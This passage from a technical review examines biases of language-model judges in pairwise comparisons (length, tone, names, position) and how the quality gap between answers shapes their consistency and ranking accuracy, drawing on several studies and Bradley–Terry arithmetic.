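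Judges do not always favour the longer answer. GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five general-purpose language models from 2026 that they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, often rejected the better answer when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The newer judges may have been right in some cases, because the better answers in these pairs were better only in clarity and coherence, which padding can damage.

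A designer can select pairs that already match, rewrite the answers to a common length, or adjust the results afterwards.

### Selecting pairs that already match

Selecting pairs that already match leaves the answers as the systems wrote them, and it resembles the desirability matching that psychologists use. However, the remaining pairs may be atypical. If one chatbot usually writes 300 words and another 100, pairs of equal length come mainly from questions where at least one answer was unusually long or short for its chatbot, so the win rate describes those unusual answers. Answers with equal word counts can also differ in other ways. For example, one 200-word answer can be dense with facts and another full of filler.

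### Rewriting answers to a common length

Zarei and colleagues tested rewriting on news summaries. To reduce the risk that the models had seen the articles in training, they used 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. Four models with downloadable weights summarised every article: GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. The same four judges as in the rerun test described earlier compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders with the article in view, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge. In the main experiments, the researchers ran the whole set twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. GPT-OSS-120b judged some of its own summaries but did not favour them. The study has no human verdicts, so it can show what influences the judges but not which summaries are better.

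The target length was 10% of the article. First drafts came within a tenth of the target for 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's summaries but only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's. The researchers then applied a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine:

1. A program counts the words and accepts any summary within 10% of the target.
2. If a draft fails, the model receives its word count, the target and the difference. It must shorten the draft while keeping the most important information, or it may add important details.
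3. After five failed drafts, the loop starts a new conversation and states a lower limit, first 80% of the target and then 60%. The program still checks against the true target.
4. After 100 drafts, the loop stops and keeps the closest one. Only 4 of the 800 summaries got this far.

| | First drafts | After length control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74% | 57% |
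| Average length of winner minus loser | 13–14 words | about 1 word |
| Correlation between length difference and verdict | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The 74% figure probably overstates the bias. Half of the pairs included a draft by GLM-4.5-Air, whose typical first draft was only 23% of the requested length. A summary that short leaves out many facts, so a judge may be right to prefer the longer one.

The longer summary still wins 57% of the time, compared with about 50% if length had no connection with the verdict. The judges may be responding to length itself, since the accepted range still allows one summary to be about a fifth longer than the other. The extra words may also carry extra facts, or the models that summarise best may tend to use more of their budget. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

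Rewriting can also change the quality that the judge is supposed to assess. The loop checks the word count but not whether the content stays the same. A model that expands a 20-word draft to 80 words has written a different summary, so the comparison measures how well the model writes to a set length rather than what it normally produces. Zarei and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of rewriting rounds and the judges' preferences. This suggests that judges did not penalise rewritten text as such, but it doesn't show that the rewrites kept the original content.

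A model told to change only an answer's length or style may still change other things. *RATE* (2024) examines this problem in reward models, which score answers during training. It compares a rewritten text with a rewrite of that rewrite instead of with the original, so that both versions carry traces of rewriting. This significantly changed the estimated effect of length. Rewriting both answers is therefore safer than rewriting one. In the summary experiment, most of GPT-OSS-120b's summaries were first drafts, while nearly all of GLM-4.5-Air's were rewrites.

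Lukassen and colleagues' emotional rewrites illustrate the same risk. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so certain rewrites may also have made the answer less clear. Only human verdicts on the same texts could show whether they did.

### Adjusting the results afterwards

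The third remedy leaves the answers unchanged and adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues show that the verdicts alone cannot determine this term when each answer has its own strength and a fixed length. Suppose a long answer scores 1 point higher than a short one on the log-odds scale. The model predicts the same verdicts whether the long answer is better by 1 or the two are equally good and the judge adds 1 for length.

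Adding more answers doesn't separate the effect of length from the strength of the answers, because raising the strength of every long answer and lowering the length term by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the length term that the researchers tried fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The effect of position can be separated, because the same two answers can appear in both orders while their quality stays fixed.

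Software may still report a length effect, but the number then depends on an added assumption. In the model that Xu and colleagues studied, the assumption is that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helps when this is roughly true and removes real quality when it is not:

- LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately attractive. In one such subset, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human verdicts from 0.58 to 0.86. This correction learned from the human verdicts themselves, so it does not show that an analyst could do the same without them.
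- On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better. The correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the analysis found from 0.52 to 0.43.

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to obtain the missing information. One is to write the same content in a short and a long version and give both versions the same strength in the model. If the rewriting did not change quality, any preference between them measures the effect of length. The other is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected results do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction only 59% of the time when length was a spurious cue.

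The mathematical problem disappears when the model assigns a strength to each chatbot rather than to each answer, because each chatbot's answers vary in length. The model can then estimate a length term, but the estimate does not show whether longer answers win because the judge favors length or because they are more complete.

### Whether side-by-side comparison amplifies the problem

A designer could also have the judge score each answer alone, then pick the answer with the higher score. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that seeing two answers together draws a judge's attention to superficial differences. They tested both formats on 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction, and on 1,131 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched human preferences.

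| Judge | LLMBar, scored singly | LLMBar, side by side | LLMBar, PRePair | MT-Bench, scored singly | MT-Bench, side by side | MT-Bench, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

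Single scoring did better on the adversarial pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. Its advantage on the adversarial pairs shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and those 2 points amount to only six pairs. Single scoring is at a disadvantage in the MT-Bench comparison because whole-number scores often tie. But side-by-side judging also did better on a third set, of 358 pairs, with finer scores and no ties (93.9% against 90.2% for GPT-4o).

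Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong side-by-side verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer alone, then compare the two with both analyses available. Asking for separate analyses while both answers were visible usually helped less, so hiding the other answer during analysis seems to matter. PRePair needs an extra call for each answer, but a designer can reuse an analysis in every pair that contains that answer.

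Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide further support in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded the preferences of four judges on MT-Bench, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers side by side, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately. In a second experiment, they made answers that broke formatting instructions more assertive. Side-by-side accuracy fell most when the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions, so the distraction again did the most harm when the answers were close in quality.

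Part of this robustness may come from coarse scoring. On pairs of equal quality, single scoring gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time. These ties were correct, but a judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss small real differences.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found such clustering in the scores models gave political texts on a scale from 1 to 9. Side-by-side comparison measured the texts better than the plain scores did, and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, was better still. The study did not add distracting features, so it is evidence about the precision of single scores, not about the amplification claim.

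The evidence indicates that pairwise comparison amplifies judges' biases when a pair includes an attractive but worse answer, at least for these judges, all from 2024 or earlier. It does not support replacing comparison everywhere. Scoring each answer separately or using PRePair makes most sense when a system may have learned to write in a style that judges favor.

### Names and labels

Designers who control length and tone may still overlook names. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose the stronger of two candidates from their résumés. They used common names of white Americans to avoid signaling ethnicity, exchanged the names between résumés and showed every pair in both orders. Claude 3 Haiku still chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%). The researchers also swapped the names while keeping the address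 and other personal details fixed, to check that the name itself was responsible.

This pair is an example picked from several, so 64% probably overstates the typical effect. The preferences also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini had only a small name bias in pairs and no detectable name bias when choosing among three candidates. Position usually had a stronger effect than names.

Labels for chatbots can influence verdicts in a similar way. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, famous model names swayed three of eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models. Even the neutral note that an assistant was a "software engineer" changed some verdicts, so a test of any added label needs a neutral label for comparison.

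### What to match

Before judging, a designer can check each pair for these differences:

- **Length:** Match word counts unless the user asked for a short or a detailed answer.
- **Elaboration:** Look for filler and impressive phrases that add no content, even when the word counts match.
- **Formatting:** Convert both answers to the same plain format unless layout is part of the task. In pairs that differed only in formatting, GPT-4o-mini always chose the formatted answer.
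- **Tone:** Look for assertive, flattering or emotional wording. Rewriting it is risky, so test the judge with altered copies of both the better and the worse answer.
- **Citations:** Check that they are real before treating them as irrelevant, because a good source can be part of an answer's quality.
- **Names and labels:** Remove them, or swap them between the options.

As with desirability matching, each further feature matched can also remove part of the quality gap, and two answers matched on everything would leave no difference to judge. After Zarei and colleagues equalised length, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the answer in the same position in both orders for 53% of pairs in one layout.

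## How the quality gap changes consistency and bias

Matching answers on length and style often brings them closer in quality, and when answers are close in quality, the order in which they are presented more easily decides the verdict. In the Bradley–Terry model with a position term, a judge's position consistency changes greatly with the quality gap even if its bias stays the same.

Suppose that coming first adds δ = 1 to an option's log-odds of winning. With a quality gap of Δ = 0.3, the better option wins with probability σ(1.3), or 79%, when it comes first and σ(−0.7), or 33%, when it comes second. When the judge sees a pair in both orders, it picks whichever option comes first both times in 0.79 × 0.67 = 53% of cases and whichever comes second both times in 0.21 × 0.33 = 7%, so its verdict changes with the order for about 60% of pairs. With Δ = 3, the better option wins 98% of the time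 when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, and the verdict changes for only 13% of pairs.

| Quality gap Δ | First position twice | Second position twice | All reversals | Reversals if δ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 7% | 61% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 7% | 60% | 49% |
| 1 | 44% | 6% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 13% | 9% |

This judge would have a position consistency of 77% on a test set in which 80% of the pairs have a gap of 3 and 20% have a gap of 0.3. It would score 50% if the proportions were reversed. Position consistencies from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar mixtures of gaps.

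The last column shows that a noisy judge without position bias also reverses more often on close pairs. The ratio of "first position twice" to "second position twice" distinguishes position bias from noise. It is about 7.4 in every row for the biased judge and would be 1 for the unbiased one.

A judge that never changes its verdict on a rerun would show a sharper pattern. With δ = 1, it would reverse on every pair with a gap below 1 and on no pair with a larger gap.

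### Gaps estimated from the judge's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of the relation between quality gap and consistency, with more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges. On MT-Bench, they compared the answers of 30 chatbots with those of one fixed opponent, the older open model Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, they compared ten models' solutions with human ones. When they plotted position consistency against a chatbot's win rate, the points formed a U-shape, with consistency lowest for chatbots that won about half the time and rising as the win rate moved away from half in either direction. Each judge's results showed this shape, though many individual points lay far from the curve.

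However, the win rates came from the same judges whose consistency they were supposed to explain. For each chatbot, Shi and colleagues counted a win in both orders as a full win and a reversal as a tie, worth half a win. They defined the gap as the distance between the resulting win rate and one half. If w is the share of questions on which the chatbot wins in both orders and l the share on which it loses in both, then

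win rate = w + (1 − w − l)/2 = 1/2 + (w − l)/2

so the measured gap is |w − l|/2. Position consistency is at least w + l, which can never be smaller than |w − l|. It follows that

position consistency ≥ 2 × measured gap

A measured gap of 0.4 therefore guarantees at least 80% consistency for any judge, so part of the U-shape follows from the definition.

Reversals also shrink the measured gap between two chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gives a better answer than its opponent to every question. A judge that reverses on 10% of the pairs and otherwise picks the better answer measures a gap of 0.45, while one that reverses on 60% measures a gap of 0.20.

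The other half of the finding, that consistency is low when the measured gap is small, does not follow from the arithmetic alone. A chatbot could win half of its questions in both orders and lose the other half in both orders, which would give a measured gap of 0 and perfect consistency. This can happen when a chatbot is much better than its opponent at mathematics and much worse at writing, because the measure averages over questions instead of describing individual pairs. The dip in the middle of the curve is therefore some evidence of a real relation between the quality gap and consistency, but its size is hard to interpret. Each MT-Bench task has only ten questions, so a few chance reversals can both move a chatbot towards the middle and lower the judge's consistency.

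The same problem affects the study's regressions, which predicted consistency from several factors at once. Leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation by about 25% on MT-Bench and 24% on DevBench, but these figures probably overstate the gap's effect. Leaving out answer length increased the unexplained variation by less than 1%. That result is informative because length does not depend on the judge's verdicts.

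Shi and colleagues also found that position preferences became more balanced as the quality gap grew, though this trend was less clear. Claude and Gemini Pro models followed it on MT-Bench, but the GPT models stayed close to neutral at every gap, so they had little directional bias for a larger gap to reduce.

Disagreement among other judges is a less circular measure of a pair's difficulty. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at most 3 of the 15 judges disagreed with the most common verdict, and on fewer than 2% of the pairs, 8 or more did. When assessing a judge not included in the count, a designer could treat pairs with many dissenters as close in quality. This helps only if the counted judges make different mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found that models from the same family often agree with each other.

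### Gaps estimated from human ratings

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoided the circularity by taking the gaps from human ratings. They used 200 texts from each of two collections, CLEAR and ASAP 2.0. CLEAR contains school reading passages that teachers compared in pairs, choosing the one students would understand more easily, and includes Bradley–Terry strengths calculated from those choices. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that human raters scored from 1 to 6. The selected essays were all written by tenth-graders about software that recognises emotions in faces.

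Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. The table shows position consistency for roughly the quarter of pairs closest in quality and the quarter farthest apart. The ranking columns give the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the texts and the human ranking. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Judge | CLEAR, closest | CLEAR, farthest | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, closest | ASAP, farthest | ASAP, ranking |
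|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

In both collections, every judge was more consistent on pairs that were far apart in quality than on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini reversed its verdict on 34% of the closest CLEAR pairs and 4% of the farthest apart. The four Ministral and Gemma models ran with settings that return the same answer on every run, so random variation between runs cannot explain their reversals.

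Human scores are also imperfect measures of the gap. The essays in the closest ASAP 2.0 pairs have the same whole-number score but can still differ in quality. For all six judges, consistency was lowest for essays with equal scores, higher for essays one point apart and highest for essays at least two points apart, so the pattern does not depend on the ties.

The direction of the position bias was much less stable than its relation to the quality gap. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed its judgment after the order was swapped, it favoured the first position in 97% of cases on CLEAR and the second in 97% of cases on ASAP 2.0.

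Some judges remain inconsistent even on distant pairs. Gemma-3-4B still reversed on about half of them. In the position-term model, its position bias often outweighs even a large difference in quality. A judge may also fail to detect a difference that human raters consider large. Brocai and Becker suspect this when a judge with a weaker position bias reverses on a distant pair, and they take the reversal as a sign that the judge's concept of the quality differs from people's.

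### What a reversal costs the ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that evaluations worry too much about close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, the natural logarithms of the better and the worse option's chances of winning differ by exactly Δ:

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the verdicts fit the model, by the size of the gap, |Δ|. At a gap of 0.3, the expected verdict is only 1.35 times as likely as the opposite one. At a gap of 3, it is 20 times as likely, so an unexpected verdict is much stronger evidence of a judge error.

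Errors on close pairs also distort a ranking of many options less than errors on distant pairs do. If a judge ranks ten texts correctly except for swapping the fifth and sixth, the Spearman correlation with the true ranking falls from 1 to 0.99. If it swaps the first and tenth instead, the correlation falls to 0.02. A single wrong verdict seldom causes a swap that large, but repeated errors on distant pairs move texts far from their correct positions.

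To test whether it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong, and not only how many, Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs. Some judges spread their disagreements evenly across all quality gaps, and others concentrated them on pairs with large gaps. Judges with more of their disagreements on large-gap pairs produced worse final rankings, even though their overall agreement was the same and their agreement on small-gap pairs was higher.

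The effect persisted when the researchers changed how they generated the strengths and the human verdicts. It was smaller when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people, and it shrank as overall agreement rose. The main simulation's 60% agreement is low for a strong judge, so where errors fall probably matters less for the best judges than that simulation suggests.

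With the real judges, Brocai and Becker compared consistency with ranking accuracy across 12 data points, one for each of the six judges on each of the two collections. Ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, but at only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Its correlation with overall consistency, which evaluations usually report, was 0.56. That last correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but 12 points are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

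The 12 points are also not independent, because each judge appears twice. Calculating the correlations separately for each collection, with the ranking accuracies taken to three decimals as published, gives a less tidy picture:

| Consistency measured on | Both collections | CLEAR only | ASAP 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest pairs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Closest pairs | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

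Consistency on distant pairs predicts ranking accuracy in both collections. Consistency on close pairs doesn't predict it on CLEAR, but predicts it almost as well as consistency on distant pairs on ASAP 2.0. Either result could be partly luck, because each collection has only six judges and their ranking accuracy differs little on ASAP 2.0. The data support measuring consistency on distant pairs, but they don't show that consistency on close pairs is uninformative.

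A judge's overall consistency can be a misleading guide to how accurately it ranks texts. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of CLEAR pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet its ranking was about as accurate (0.68 against 0.69). When a judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, they amount to a tie, which favours neither text. The few pairs on which Gemma-3-4B was consistent were enough to rank the texts roughly, though not to separate those in the middle.

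Reversals on close pairs also explain most of the apparent contradictions in these rankings. Suppose text A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. A judge may reverse on A against B and on B against C, which makes both pairs look tied, but consistently prefer A to C because that gap is larger. These results are consistent if a tie means that the judge could not tell the texts apart, rather than that the texts are exactly equal. None of the judges produced a full cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

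The argument that close pairs matter little has limits. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that if a leaderboard compares only the best current models, nearly all of its pairs may be close, and the ranking then depends on them. Errors on close pairs also average out only if they don't consistently favour the same options. Showing each pair in both orders balances position but not a preference for length, which can move every long answer up the ranking. Finally, the study used small judges and educational texts, and its authors expected larger judges to perform too well on these collections to show clear differences.

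### Gaps that the judge cannot see

A large difference in quality helps only if the judge can detect it. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied this directly with 7,609 Italian questions. Five models chose between two answers in both orders under three conditions:

- With low uncertainty, the model saw a passage containing the correct answer, along with the correct answer and a plausible wrong one.
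- With medium uncertainty, it saw the same two answers without the passage.
- With high uncertainty, it saw two irrelevant wrong answers without the passage. The researchers labelled one of them "correct" only to keep track of it.

The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the designated answer when that answer came first than when it came second. Negative numbers mean the model chose the answer more often when it came second.

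| Model | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9 | +37 | +54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1 | +3 | −18 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1 | −12 | +42 |

The effect of order grew with uncertainty for all five models. The low and medium conditions are the most useful comparison because both use the same right answer and the same wrong answer, so the real quality gap is the same. Without the passage, the models often could not tell which answer was right, and their position preferences had more influence. A pair may therefore be easy for an expert with the right source but look close to a judge without it.

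The high-uncertainty condition is less like an ordinary comparison because neither option answers the question. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2 failed to return a valid choice in more than a fifth of these cases. The experiment had only three conditions and no numerical scale of uncertainty, so it cannot support Labruna and colleagues' claim that the bias grows exponentially.

Phi-4-14B favoured the second position under medium uncertainty and the first under high uncertainty, so a single fixed δ cannot describe its preference. Uncertainty made order matter more, but which position the models favoured depended on the material. All five models also favoured the second position when they compared similar replies from an online debating forum without seeing the post the replies addressed.

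Accuracy on the pairs a judge reverses does not show whether those pairs are difficult. If one answer is better, a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped must be right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy in either order will therefore be close to 50% on these pairs, however easy they are, provided that the better answer comes first about half the time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports accuracy for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with reference verdicts. In the first order shown, the judges agreed with the reference on 47–51% of the pairs they later reversed and on 60–69% of the others. They were wrong on about a third of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, so consistency is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

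### Answers from one model and lightly edited stories

Designers without human ratings can vary the quality gap by choosing where the answers come from. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

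Judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders and could declare ties. The table shows the share of pairs for which the verdicts in the two orders differed.

| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

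All 13 general-purpose models in the main test were less consistent on the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases and GPT-5-Chat on well over two fifths, although the study's abstract gives nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

These figures include both reversals and pairs that a judge called equal in one order but not in the other. The second kind is a milder inconsistency and is likely when answers are close.

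Feng and colleagues checked in two ways that the hard version is in fact harder. A separate model trained to score answers gave the six answers more similar scores, and human raters needed 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3. The judges' inconsistency does not seem to come from the writing style of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced its answers with those of a Qwen model of similar ability, one small judge's inconsistency barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%.

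Still, answers from the same model can differ in quality. On mathematics questions, Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 36.7% of pairs in the easy version and 29.2% in the hard version, against the general trend. This is possibly because a model can solve a problem in one attempt and fail in the next, which leaves a clear gap between its two answers. A designer who wants pairs of similar quality therefore needs to check the answers themselves as well as which model wrote them.

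Some of the inconsistency on close pairs is avoidable. When a judge wrote a list of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question, its inconsistency on the hard version fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. Inconsistency on close pairs matters most when a developer uses individual verdicts to train a model or to pick the best of several answers by the same model, because these uses depend on close pairs and errors don't average out as they can in a large ranking.

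Inconsistency also rose among 20 graduate students, from 14.5% on the easy version to 33.2% on the hard one. But different students saw the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and cannot be used to compare one person's consistency with an AI judge's.

An even closer comparison uses two lightly edited versions of the same story. Lech Mazur (2026) ran such a test after GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first option in everyday use. Judges rated both versions and could decline to choose. Among pairs where a judge made a choice in both orders, the median model picked a different story after the swap 45% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 66% of the time, more often than noise alone would explain. Averaged over the models, judges picked the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale when it came first.

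The reversal rate also depends on how often a judge picks a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20%, but gave usable choices in both orders for only 55% of the pairs. Mazur tested judges only on close pairs, so the results don't show how much judges improve as the quality gap widens. For some stories, neither version may be better. A judge that reverses on such a pair hasn't missed a correct answer, but its firm preference is still an error.

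### Similar wording and similar quality

In Zarei and colleagues' length-controlled experiment with news summaries, the two summaries in a pair were only slightly more similar when a judge reversed than when it did not, which seems to contradict the other results. The researchers measured similarity in meaning and wording with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar texts and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.876 for the 3,412 cases in which a judge reversed and 0.868 for the 6,188 in which it did not.

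The difference in similarity between reversed and stable pairs is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is only 0.11 standard deviations. If both sets of values follow bell curves, a random reversed pair is more similar than a random stable pair only about 53% of the time. Reversed pairs were more similar in five of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. The difference was even smaller on a second measure, which compares who did what to whom in the two texts.

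This is not strong evidence against the effect of the quality gap, because similar texts can differ in quality. Suppose one summary of a medical study says that the drug reduced deaths by 12%, and another says that it increased deaths by 12%. They share nearly all their words, but one is wrong about the main finding. Summaries with little text in common can also be equally useful, for example if one describes how a study worked and the other explains what it means for patients. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries in their study, so they could not measure the quality gap.

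The range of pairs was also narrow. The two summaries in each pair covered the same article at nearly the same length, and capable models wrote all of them. If the quality gaps were small too, the position-term model predicts almost no visible relation between the gap and the reversal rate. With δ = 1, the predicted reversal rate is 61% at a gap of 0, 58% at 0.5, and 13% at 3. A researcher who tested only gaps below 0.5 could easily conclude that the gap does not matter.

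Zarei and colleagues similarly suggest that judges fall back on position whenever they must choose without a clear difference in quality, and that nearly all the pairs in their study lacked such a difference. The reversal rate on these pairs still ranged from 24% to 53% across judges and layouts, so position can determine the verdict when the quality gap is small, but how often it does depends on the judge and the prompt.

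The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because similarity did predict which pairs judges called equal. When judges could answer "equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs on which they chose a summary both times. That difference is 0.38 standard deviations, more than three times the difference between reversed and stable pairs. Judges seem to treat similarity as a sign that two summaries are equal, but similarity only weakly predicts whether they will reverse when they have to choose. Human quality ratings of the same summaries would show whether the quality gap predicts those reversals better.

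## Choosing which pairs to compare on a limited budget

A designer whose budget does not cover every pair has to decide how many comparisons to run and how far apart in quality the paired options should be. Comparing all n options with each other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls to the judge. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs and need 2,450 calls. A budget of 1,000 calls covers 500 of those pairs in both orders, so each option is compared with 20 others on average.

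Ranking chatbots takes more comparisons because the judge compares their answers to many questions. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. With 231 pairs of models answering every prompt, each of the five judges had 173,250 pairs of answers to compare.

Comparing a small share of the possible pairs is often enough. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six judges which of two medical exam questions was harder. Each question was compared with about 40 others, which was 6% of the possible pairs in a set of 667 questions. The researchers then discarded comparisons at random. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question were enough to reach about 95% of the correlation with real difficulty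 achieved with 40. The best judge's correlation on this set was 0.41 with 10 comparisons and 0.42 with 40. The worst judge's rose only from 0.16 with five comparisons to 0.17 with 40, so more comparisons did not make up for poor judgement.

Research with human judges points to similar numbers. Xiong and colleagues report that Kinnear, Jones and Davies reanalysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and concluded that about ten comparisons per object are generally enough.

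Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, is more pessimistic about long lists. If a judge errs on 5% of verdicts and sees every pair in both orders, the best of ten texts wins all its comparisons with probability 0.95¹⁸, or 40%. For the best of a hundred texts, the probability is 0.004%. But a text can lose a few comparisons and still come first.

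### Linking all the options

The Bradley–Terry model estimates only relative strengths, so it cannot show which of two groups of options is better if the judge never compares an option from one group with an option from the other. For the same reason, as Cattelan notes, an analyst can combine separate studies only if they share at least one option.

The chosen pairs must connect all the options, so that a path of compared pairs leads from any option to any other. Connecting n options takes at least n − 1 pairs. Even then, the options' strengths have finite estimates only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

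### What one verdict reveals about a gap

Fisher information measures how much a verdict helps to estimate the gap Δ between two options. In the Bradley–Terry model it equals p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ) is the better option's chance of winning. The information from independent verdicts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap (the typical size of its error) is one divided by the square root of the total.

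| Quality gap Δ | Chance that the better option wins | Information per verdict | Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

Closely matched options seem the most informative to compare because their results are hardest to predict. When one option is almost certain to win, seeing it win adds little information. This assumes the verdicts are independent, so repeating a prompt adds nothing if the judge always gives the same answer.

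Brocai and Becker found that consistency on distant pairs best predicts how accurately a judge ranks texts. This seems to conflict with the formula, but the formula assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and measures how precisely its verdicts locate the options. Brocai and Becker tested whether the verdicts could be trusted at all, and distant pairs are useful for that because they are easy to judge.

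Suppose a designer wants to tell a sound judge from one that guesses at random, using pairs whose quality gaps (Δ) are known from another source. At Δ = 3, the sound judge picks the better option in at least eight of ten pairs 99% of the time, and the random judge does so 5% of the time. At Δ = 0.3, the sound judge is right on only 57% of pairs, so the designer would need about 280 pairs for an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the 5% significance level.

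In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in their review of earlier work that the best pairs also depend on the answers' strengths, which nobody knows before the comparisons begin. To train a model, they generate many answers to each prompt and pay people to compare only the pairs chosen for their expected effect on the trained model. This took fewer human verdicts than common selection rules did, but the pairs it favours may not be the best ones for estimating every answer's strength.

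### How position bias shifts the best gap

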